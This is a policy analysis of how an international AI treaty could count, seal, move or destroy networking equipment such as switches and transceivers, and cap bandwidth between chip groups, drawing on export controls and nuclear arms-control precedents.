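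*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also focuses on AI chips. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make a large network a less reliable sign of training. An appendix covers "fixed sets", small groups of tightly linked chips that cannot easily connect to others.

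The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In this scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by one of its contributors, the two governments locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The summary mentions bandwidth only as a security measure, with links out of those data centres so slow that stealing a model would take decades. It does not mention a register of switches or transceivers.

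The most detailed recent work on networks also measures traffic instead of counting equipment. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, while running a finished model sent about 10 kilobytes per second, a hundred-thousandth as much. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second for their set-up. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, the traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send at the proposed limit.

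Traffic limits do nothing about stored chips, which send no traffic. But the limits depend on some counting, because the owner has to show that the monitoring covers every link between servers. To confirm this, an inspector would need a list of the ports and cables in the building.

### What export controls show about definitions

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that met two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The rule covered only chips that met both, so a maker could avoid it by slowing a chip's links without changing its processor.

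Nvidia slowed the links between chips in two products it sold to China. The A100 could exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, while its Chinese version, the A800, could exchange 400. The H100 could exchange 900, and its Chinese version, the H800, was also limited to 400. DeepSeek's engineers, who trained V3 on H800s, avoided tensor parallelism because it ran poorly over the slower links.

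In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth test. It kept a threshold for processing performance and added one for performance relative to the chip's area, to prevent further workarounds. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800. The government used bandwidth as a criterion again in April 2025, when it restricted the H20. Nvidia disclosed that the restriction also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

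The 2022 threshold failed largely because it was close to the speed of existing products. Nvidia only had to slow the A100's links by a third, and they were still fast enough for training. The draft agreement's 25 Gbit/s test is 192 times lower than the 2022 threshold, although it applies to links between servers, not to a single chip. A maker could hardly sell a useful training system with links slower than that.

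A threshold for counting switches would be more like the 2022 rule. It would have to be set near the capacity of current products, because a much lower one would cover most of the world's office equipment. If a treaty counted switches of 25.6 terabits per second and above, makers could sell 24-terabit ones. They could also sell a large switch with some of its ports turned off in software, so the treaty would need to define capacity by what the chip can do, not how the maker has configured it.

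Older controls define networking equipment by its purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, lists equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. An ordinary 400 Gbit/s port is now 25 times as fast, so speed no longer distinguishes special equipment from ordinary equipment. The entry exempts passive parts and ordinary network interfaces. A company that sells the same Ethernet switch to banks and AI laboratories can truthfully say it did not specially design the switch for either.

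### Which parts inspectors could count

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips more than data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. Some networking parts also come from very few companies, but others come from dozens.

| Part | Rough number | Size | Serial number | Other civilian use | Could inspectors count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
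| NVLink switch tray | Under 2.5 million | A tray the width of a rack | Yes | None | Yes |
| InfiniBand switch | No public figure | A rack-mounted box | Yes | Supercomputers | Probably |
| Fast Ethernet switch | At least 290,000 sold a year | A rack-mounted box | Yes | Clouds, telecoms, large companies | With a lot of work |
| Network card | About one per accelerator, plus those in other servers | Hand-sized | Yes | Almost every server | Only at declared sites |
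| Fast transceiver | About 87 million shipped in 2025–26 | Finger-sized | Yes, but easy to change | Clouds and telecoms | Not accurately |
| Copper cable and fibre | Unknown | Varies | Often none | Everywhere | No |

(The figure for trays is an upper limit, calculated as if all 20.2 million of the world's frontier AI chips were in NVL72 racks. The figure for Ethernet switches is calculated from IDC's sales data at $96,000 per switch. That price includes optics, so the real number is probably higher.)

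NVLink switch trays are the easiest networking equipment to count. Nvidia knows how many it has sold and to whom, and phone companies and banks have no legitimate reason to own spares. A count of the trays also gives the number of GPUs they can serve, because an NVL72 rack has one tray for every eight GPUs. *Predict before you read*, an online explainer, gives the same ratio for Nvidia's newer Rubin racks.

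A fast transceiver stores its serial number on a small memory chip, which the switch can read. The operator of a running data centre could therefore list every installed module in minutes without handling any. However, suppliers routinely rewrite this memory to make modules work in other companies' switches, and a state could do the same to give two modules the same serial number. Modules stored in boxes, which matter most for a breakout, would not appear on an electronic list.

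They would also be easy to hide. A common type of module takes up about 30 cubic centimetres, so the reference cluster's 197,000 modules have a volume of roughly 6 cubic metres without packaging. They would fit in a large delivery van. The 5,120 switches, in their slimmest form, would take up about 65 cubic metres, or one long shipping container, and several containers once boxed. (Both volumes are calculations from typical dimensions.)

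Network cards are almost as small as transceivers, and ordinary servers use them too. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the firmware of AI chips or network cards could report when too many chips are connected. But the cards already in use lack this feature, and a government with skilled engineers might be able to remove it.

### What a count might reveal

Chip registers will probably miss some chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's computing stock. If those 660,000 were all H100s in clusters like the reference cluster, they would need about 2 million transceivers and 52,000 switches. Investigators who had lost track of the chips might still find this networking equipment.

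A count could also provide evidence that a state was preparing to restart sealed chips. The state would want switches before it cut any seals, so an unexplained stock of them might give other governments months of warning, compared with weeks from a broken seal. Wasil and colleagues propose watching customs records for sudden surges in imports of critical hardware and asking banks to report unusual purchases. Both methods could apply to switches, though they list shell companies and local manufacturing among the ways to evade these checks.

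Ordinary purchases would make such a surge hard to recognise. A permitted data centre for running models might have 10,000 GPUs, like Deutsche Telekom's site in Germany. Seven sites of that size would need about as much networking equipment as the reference cluster. Unusual orders would stand out more if a treaty had reduced the building of new clusters, but running models might keep demand for networking equipment high.

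Even an unexplained stock of networking equipment would not show how many accelerators a state planned to connect. SemiAnalysis notes that the network layout of a large H100 cluster depends on the preferred vendor, the workload and the budget. The reference cluster could use anywhere from 768 to 5,120 switches, depending on the layout.

Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by adding up the capacity of the switches instead of counting them. A full-speed network needs three to five 400 Gbit/s ports per accelerator, or 1,200 to 2,000 Gbit/s of switching capacity, however many switches provide it. A state that accepted a slower network would need less capacity per accelerator.

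### Small errors in large numbers

To find undeclared equipment, inspectors would have to work out what ought to be in the country and subtract what they could find:

undeclared = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

Every term has some error, and for transceivers the errors would be larger than the amount that matters. Suppose China assembles half of the 63 million fast transceivers that TrendForce forecast for 2026. A 1 per cent error in inspectors' figure for Chinese production would then be 315,000 modules, enough for one and a half reference clusters.

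A government could also secretly keep working modules by reporting them as broken. If 2 per cent of China's estimated 13 million fast transceivers failed each year, operators would throw away 260,000. For AI chips, Scher and colleagues address this problem by counting broken ones as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. Doing the same for cheap modules that fail in such numbers would take a great deal of work.

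Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, up to 80 kilograms could be unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and checks of how the plant operates. Inspectors of networking equipment could use these methods at a few factories and data centres, but not at every telephone exchange in a country.

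The labor needed for counting is a weaker objection. Scanning 87 million transceivers at one minute each would take about 725 person-years, and checking 290,000 switches at ten minutes each would take about 24. These figures assume 2,000 working hours a year and exclude travel. Governments willing to halt frontier AI could staff either count.

The United States requires drug companies and pharmacies to trace certain prescription medicines by individual package, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent for tracking chips. This shows that an industry can keep records on vast numbers of small items. But the US government wants drug tracing to work, while a government preparing to break a treaty might help companies falsify their records.

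Operators would object more to giving inspectors access. A list of the switches in a telephone network, with their models and locations, would help a foreign intelligence agency choose targets. Military and intelligence networks also use some of the same products as company networks. Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, and inspecting civilian communications would extend that concern well beyond AI companies. Members might submit encrypted lists and reveal only the entries inspectors chose to check, but these lists would still omit any hidden equipment.

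False accusations could damage the treaty too. Inspectors who treated every gap of 200,000 transceivers as a possible secret cluster would raise alarms over clerical errors and late deliveries, but ignoring gaps of that size would let a state hide enough transceivers for a cluster.

### Narrower registers

A treaty could count only switches above a set capacity. A limit of 12.8 terabits per second would cover the reference cluster's switches and the generation before them, but exclude most office equipment. A state could avoid the limit by using older 100 Gbit/s switches, but it would need nearly three times as many and get a quarter of the bandwidth. This is a real handicap, which a state could tolerate by synchronising less often. The register would still include a large share of cloud data centres, since most spending on data-centre switches is already on fast ports.

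A register of only scale-up parts would exclude nearly all civilian networks. If inspectors had removed the NVLink trays from stored racks, the register could help them notice if a state was collecting replacements. If the racks still had their trays, the register would add little to a count of the racks themselves. It would not limit the scale-out network, so a state could still connect complete racks with ordinary Ethernet. It would also work badly for Google's TPUs, which link directly to one another without comparable switch trays.

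The register could instead start at the factory, since a few designers and manufacturers account for most fast switch chips. Members could add these chips to the "relevant hardware" in the draft agreement's unwritten annex. Inspectors would count the chips as they left the packaging plant and record which switch maker received them. Telephone companies and banks would not have to let inspectors into their buildings.

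Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors at a factory's gate weigh, and sometimes X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A switch chip is small enough to fit in a pocket, so inspectors would need to be on the packaging line instead, with enough information about each design to tell a switch chip from other large chips.

Factory counts would also miss all equipment sold before the treaty. They would become more useful as operators replaced older switches, but a state that left early could use unregistered stock. Inspectors could cover some of that gap by listing the switches in declared AI data centres, where they would already have access to count accelerators. They would still have no record of older switches elsewhere, so a government that expected to sign a treaty would have a reason to buy extra switches first.

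## Should networking equipment be sealed, moved or destroyed?

Inspectors can count the transceivers they remove from a cluster when its chips go into storage, even though they cannot count every transceiver in a country. The treaty then needs a rule for what happens to the removed equipment. This table compares five choices for the reference cluster, assuming power and cooling are ready.

| Choice | What the state can do on the day it breaks the seals | Added delay | Cost to the owner | Can the owner undo it? | Ease of checking |
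|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal it in place with the chips | Turn on the power and start testing | Almost none | Loss of use | Yes, at once | Very easy |
| Store it at another site in the country | Load it onto lorries | Up to 4 months | Loss of use, plus removal and refitting | Yes, in months | Easy |
| Hold it in another country | Ask for it back, or look for replacements | Up to 4 months if the host agrees, 1 to 11 if not | The same, plus the risk of never getting it back | Only with the host's help | Easy |
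| Release it to civilian use | Requisition it, or something similar | 1 to 4 months | Small, after resale | Partly | Hard after the sale |
| Destroy it | Requisition or order replacements | 1 to 11 months | About $491 million | No | Easy |

(The delays come from the earlier estimates for installation, requisition and new production. They are on top of the days to a month that a complete hall would need. The last column covers only declared equipment, since none of these choices reveals switches hidden elsewhere.)

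### Sealing the network in with the chips

If the treaty seals a complete data hall, a state that breaks the seals only has to restore power and replace failed parts to have a working cluster. The reference cluster could then pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about four hours. Broken seals would alert other governments but hardly slow the state down, so sealing makes sense only if those governments can respond within days.

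Iran's nuclear programme gives an idea of how quickly stored equipment can return to use. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which it joins with pipes into groups called cascades. A centrifuge without its pipework is a little like an accelerator without a network. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to cut its basic centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. The deal's text, in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231*, required Iran to remove its surplus centrifuges along with their pipework, valves, pressure sensors and frequency inverters. At the Fordow plant, Iran also had to remove electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and some of the blocks holding the centrifuges. Most of this equipment went into a single hall at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored it continuously.

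The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. On 7 September 2019 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to install more advanced centrifuges. *Iran Commits New Breach of Fraying Nuclear Deal, Expands Enrichment* (Murphy, 2019) reported that within three weeks Iran was reinstalling two cascades of 164 machines each that it had removed under the deal. By mid-November, less than ten weeks after it told the IAEA, both cascades were back in place and Iran had begun collecting enriched uranium, according to a memo by the American think tank FDD (2019).

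In March 2020 the IAEA was still continuously monitoring all the centrifuges and infrastructure left in storage, according to the energy newsletter MEES. But inspectors could stay only as long as Iran let them. Iran ordered the agency to remove monitoring equipment in 2022, and VOA reported in 2023 that the agency had reinstalled only some of it.

Iran's experience may understate the danger of storing chips and networks together. A reinstalled cascade has to run for a long time to build up a useful stock of uranium, while a large cluster could break the draft treaty's limit on its first day. However, reinstalling 328 centrifuges is much less work than reinstalling 65,536 accelerators.

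A bigger difference is that inspectors could not control replacement Ethernet switches as tightly as replacement centrifuges, because banks and cloud companies buy the switches too. The Iran nuclear deal gave inspectors an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, two parts of every centrifuge, and let them monitor the machines that made them. Iran could make new centrifuges of its basic model only if its stock of spares fell to 500 or below.

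### A separate depot

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a precedent for keeping parts of a weapon apart. Under the text on the Reagan Library website, the United States and the Soviet Union had to move their shorter-range missiles and the launchers to separate elimination sites, at least 1,000 kilometres apart, and keep them there until they destroyed them.

If networking equipment were moved off-site, almost all of the delay in reviving a cluster would come from reinstalling the equipment, which takes roughly one to four months. An owner that had labelled every cable and left the fibre in the ceiling would probably finish near the lower end of that range. Distance would add much less delay, because the reference cluster's switches and transceivers fit in a few shipping containers and a lorry can cover 1,000 kilometres in a day or two.

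The depot would have to hold the leaf and spine switches as well as the core switches, because a pod left intact could reach the draft treaty's limit in 11 days.

Another advantage of a depot is that other governments know where to find the equipment. Scher and colleagues want members to gather their AI chips in declared facilities partly because the chips would be easier to disable there if a member broke the treaty. A warehouse of switches would be a much smaller target than a data centre, and disabling it would leave the accelerators unharmed. The advantage would be smaller if the state could get replacement switches from its own cloud companies.

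Inspectors would need to check that the owner had not filled the depot with broken modules and kept the good ones. They could do this by testing a random sample. If 1 per cent of the 197,000 modules were broken, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Some modules would fail for innocent reasons, so inspectors should test them when the equipment arrives, before anyone can blame failures on its age.

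### Custody abroad

If another country held the equipment, a state could not get it back just by breaking a seal. It would have to persuade the host to return it, take it by force or find replacements. If the host refused, the state would be in the same position as if the equipment had been destroyed, except that it might hope to recover it later.

Iran also sent material abroad under its nuclear deal. The UN Security Council text required Iran to dilute any enriched uranium beyond 300 kilograms or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The buyer could use the uranium, and Iran did not expect it back. An owner that sent switches abroad, however, would presumably want them back when the treaty ended, perhaps after many years.

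The United States and China would probably struggle to agree on a host country, because neither would want an ally of the other to hold its equipment. Each would also worry that someone had tampered with the switches, so it would have to inspect them and reinstall their software before trusting them with valuable models. The host might be tempted to use the equipment for its own chips, so inspectors would have to seal it there as well.

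Foreign custody would work best for parts that a state could not replace at home. For countries other than the United States, the obvious candidate is Nvidia's NVLink switch trays, because only Nvidia makes them. Sending the trays abroad would also preserve their value, since an NVL72 rack is much worse at running large models without them. Sending ordinary Ethernet switches abroad would do little for the treaty, and the owner would risk losing them.

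### Civilian use and destruction

Selling the equipment to cloud and telecoms companies would recover some of its cost. Most Ethernet switches and transceivers would sell, but InfiniBand switches would have a smaller market and NVLink trays almost none. After the sale, inspectors could no longer easily track the equipment. If the government left the treaty, it could requisition the equipment that day, or take newer equipment from the same companies.

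The Iran deal also converted equipment to civilian use, but under much closer supervision. Fordow was to become a nuclear, physics and technology centre, where Iran could keep 1,044 centrifuges and use 348 of them to make stable isotopes. Inspectors could visit every day. A comparable treaty would allow networking equipment only in declared data centres, which would rule out most of the buyers.

For a single cluster, it may make little difference whether the equipment is destroyed or sold. By the earlier estimate, either the American or the Chinese government could supply the reference cluster from less than 2 per cent of its country's fast transceivers, so destroying one cluster's worth would barely reduce what it could requisition. The estimate of up to 11 months applies only if the state cannot take equipment from its own companies and must have it made.

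Destruction would matter more for a very large stockpile. Five million accelerators would need 15 to 20 million transceivers, depending on the design, which is more than China's estimated stock of 13 million. But a state could still start by reviving part of the stockpile, and factories could supply the remaining transceivers over time. To keep the delay long, the treaty would have to limit new production and the equipment in permitted data centres, as well as require the old equipment to be destroyed.

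The INF Treaty both required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their intermediate-range missiles and launchers within three years, along with the associated support structures and equipment, and banned them from producing new ones. Richter reports in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that they had finished the eliminations by 1 June 1991.

The treaty's procedures were designed to prevent repairs. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, required the United States to cut the chassis of each Pershing II launcher in two somewhere other than an assembly joint. The foundations of demolished launch shelters had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until an on-site inspection. An inspector recorded the number and type of items just before they were destroyed, and both sides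 confirmed the result in writing. Inspectors could follow much the same procedure when network switches are shredded, and would only have to do it once, whereas a depot needs monitoring for as long as an agreement lasts.

The protocol let the two countries remove the nuclear warhead devices and guidance parts before destruction, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they could adapt the warheads for other weapons. They kept some of the most valuable parts and destroyed the equipment that delivered the warheads. A treaty might similarly let countries keep accelerators while requiring them to destroy the networking equipment that connects them.

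However, phone companies did not own thousands of missile launchers that could have replaced the destroyed ones. Even after the missiles were destroyed and production was banned, American officials concluded in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2017 that Russia was violating the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, according to Russia Matters. Russia had to develop and test that missile, which American intelligence could detect, whereas a state that wanted to replace its switches could buy an existing model.

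Destroying networks would still cost less than destroying chips. At the earlier estimate of $34,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, the reference cluster's chips and servers cost about $2.2 billion, more than four times as much as its network. Replacing the network for five million accelerators would cost about $37 billion. Governments might accept that loss for a year's delay, but probably not for the six weeks that requisition could take.

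Networking equipment could be disabled without shredding it, using methods like those in the Iran nuclear deal. The deal required Iran to make one centrifuge cascade inoperable by removing its rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipework, and to fill openings in the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete. Filling a switch's ports with resin would have a similar effect and would be quick and easy to inspect. However, a skilled workshop might be able to move the switch chip to a new circuit board, so the treaty should require owners to destroy the chip too.

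### How stored equipment ages

Switches and transceivers would probably survive several years in a dry warehouse with few failures. There is little direct evidence about large stocks of this equipment, so this estimate relies on how the individual parts age.

Switch chips change very little without power, but other parts of a switch are weaker. Lubricant in the fans can thicken, some capacitors in the power supplies deteriorate over years without voltage, and the flash memory that holds the switch's software gradually loses data. In most data-centre switches the fans and power supplies slide out, so technicians can replace them quickly. Technicians can also reload the software if they kept a copy.

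Lasers wear out mainly because of heat and the current that runs through them. A laser in storage has no current and can stay cool. Engineers estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation, which gives the ratio between the speed of ageing in a hot test and in cool storage:

F = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the storage temperature and T₂ is the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heat speeds up the process, and k is Boltzmann's constant.

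A common industry test keeps optical parts at 85°C for 2,000 hours. This equals about 35 years at 20°C if E is 0.7 electronvolts, but only about four years if E is 0.4. These are calculations with typical values, and E varies with the cause of failure. The equation also leaves out moisture, which can corrode a module that is not properly sealed.

Connectors need the most care. Dust on the end of a fibre can block or scatter light, and the metal contacts of modules and cables can corrode in damp air. Caps, dry packaging and cleaning prevent most of this damage. Removing and refitting equipment may do more harm than leaving it in place, which slightly favours moving it to a separate depot if the aim is to delay reviving the chips.

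If 5 per cent of the modules failed, the reference cluster would lose about 10,000 of them. The state could replace them from civilian stocks or start with a slightly smaller network. The accelerators would also have aged, and might have more failures than the network. If a treaty is meant to make the equipment useless, it should require the equipment to be destroyed rather than rely on decay.

The owner might ask to power up stored switches occasionally, or to use them as spares. The Iran deal let Iran replace a failed centrifuge of its basic model with a stored one of the same type, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. A similar rule for switches would keep permitted data centres running, slowly use up the sealed stock, and give the owner less reason to order new equipment.

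### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not specify whether networking equipment should be sealed, moved or destroyed. Its rules on destruction apply only to AI chips. Owners could destroy chips only under oversight and with approved methods, which the draft leaves to an annex that does not exist yet, and the member country would submit a destruction certificate. A company that shut down a cluster would need certificates for its AI chips but could sell the switches to anyone in the country.

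The same clause bans the salvage or resale of components from scrapped AI chips unless the treaty's technical body authorises it. The clause is less clear about networking parts that share a board with the chips, such as the NVLink switches on an eight-chip board. If the ban covered these parts, it would stop a state from stockpiling spares from discarded servers. On any normal reading, it would not cover switches in separate boxes.

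The power-off clause is broader. It applies to "AI hardware", which includes networking equipment. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that the hardware is not doing prohibited work, the owner must turn it off, and inspectors must keep verifying that it stays off. The order would cover the switches in a data hall but leave them connected to the accelerators, which is the arrangement with the shortest breakout time.

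To guard against breakout, Scher and colleagues propose a clause that would allow limits on the yearly production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile enough to move quickly after leaving. They propose no such clause for switches or transceivers. A treaty that destroyed the networks of stored clusters would need a similar clause for this equipment.

The web version of the draft, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a clause that would let the treaty's executive council require a member found in violation to give up AI hardware. The draft's definition of AI hardware could include switches, though the clause does not say who would receive them. The penalty might suit a minor breach, such as failing to declare a small cluster, but a government that had already decided to leave the treaty would probably ignore it.

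Two changes would bring networks into these rules. The treaty could require certificates for scrapped switches above a set capacity, and it could require owners to remove the leaf, spine and core switches from any large cluster that stays off for more than a few months. Inspectors would still not have to track equipment in the rest of the economy, so a government could still requisition switches from there.

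### Capping bandwidth for chips in use

Accelerators that stay in permitted use need a different rule, because they still need network connections. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose a cap of about 1 Mbit/s between groups of chips, which would be fast enough for sending text but too slow for sharing gradients.

The cap is based on Llama 3.1 405B running on groups of 128 H100s. The model reads about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, or 40,000 on a full group. At 17 bits per token, a full group reads 85 kilobytes per second. The estimate assumes that better training methods could let developers synchronise 100 times less often and compress what they send by a factor of 100. Even then, the cap is about a hundredth of what training would need.

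| Use of a 128-chip group | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB |
| Training with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB |
| Proposed cap | 125 KB |
| Reading text for a finished model | 85 KB |

Newer chips have already made the cap too tight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 might handle 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, the group would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, which is 11 times the proposed cap. By their figures, training the same model normally takes about 134 gigabytes per second, so cutting the traffic by the same factor of 10,000 would leave 13.4 megabytes per second. The gap between permitted and prohibited use would then be less than tenfold. Better text compression could widen the gap again, since Scher and Thiergart expect one bit per token to be enough.

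Images are harder to fit under a bandwidth cap. In tests on four GPUs, Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second for image generation. Video needed less, because the GPUs took longer to make each clip. A treaty might have to set different caps for different services, and inspectors would then need to know which service each group of chips was running.

Loading a model is also a problem, because copying Llama 3.1 405B into a group at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch, visible to inspectors, that owners could briefly set to a faster speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading each model first onto a server that the inspectors trust, so that the inspectors can check the model before it enters the group.

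The cap also does not limit training inside a group. Under the draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed, 128 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about three months. Smaller groups would take longer but could not run the largest models well. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes giving each group only the memory, storage and bandwidth it needs to serve models up to a fixed size. Its example is a model of about 6 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 75 H100s at one byte per parameter. A group of that size could reach the limit in about five months, so inspectors would still need a way to check what the group was doing.

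A cap would partly affect reinforcement learning. The text of the model's attempts would fit under a suitable cap, but sending all the new parameters of a trillion-parameter model takes 185 days at 1 Mbit/s, so the groups could receive full updates only when the fast setting was on. Methods that change only a small part of the model would send much less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both cases to future work.

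Inspectors would also have to confirm that no other link connected the groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable", because it runs on the owner's machines and the owner reports the results. A physical cap is harder to fake but needs regular inspections and control over the supply of approved cables. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work acknowledges that indirect checks like this are hard to make robust, especially as distributed training improves.

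How long a cap would remain useful is a matter of judgment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* offers the guess that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around such constraints, if they can at all, but says that powerful AI could shorten this. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. The internet connections used in that run were far faster than the proposed cap.

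A state leaving the treaty could turn the fast switches back on in a day if they were still in the building. The treaty could instead require moving them to a depot and leaving each group a 1 Gbit/s link for loading models. Loading Llama 3.1 405B over that link would take less than two hours. A state that broke the treaty could start training over those links immediately, since they carry about ten times the traffic that Scher and Thiergart's low-traffic case needs. But it would depend on methods that no one has publicly tested at that scale, and it would have to reinstall the original network to train normally.
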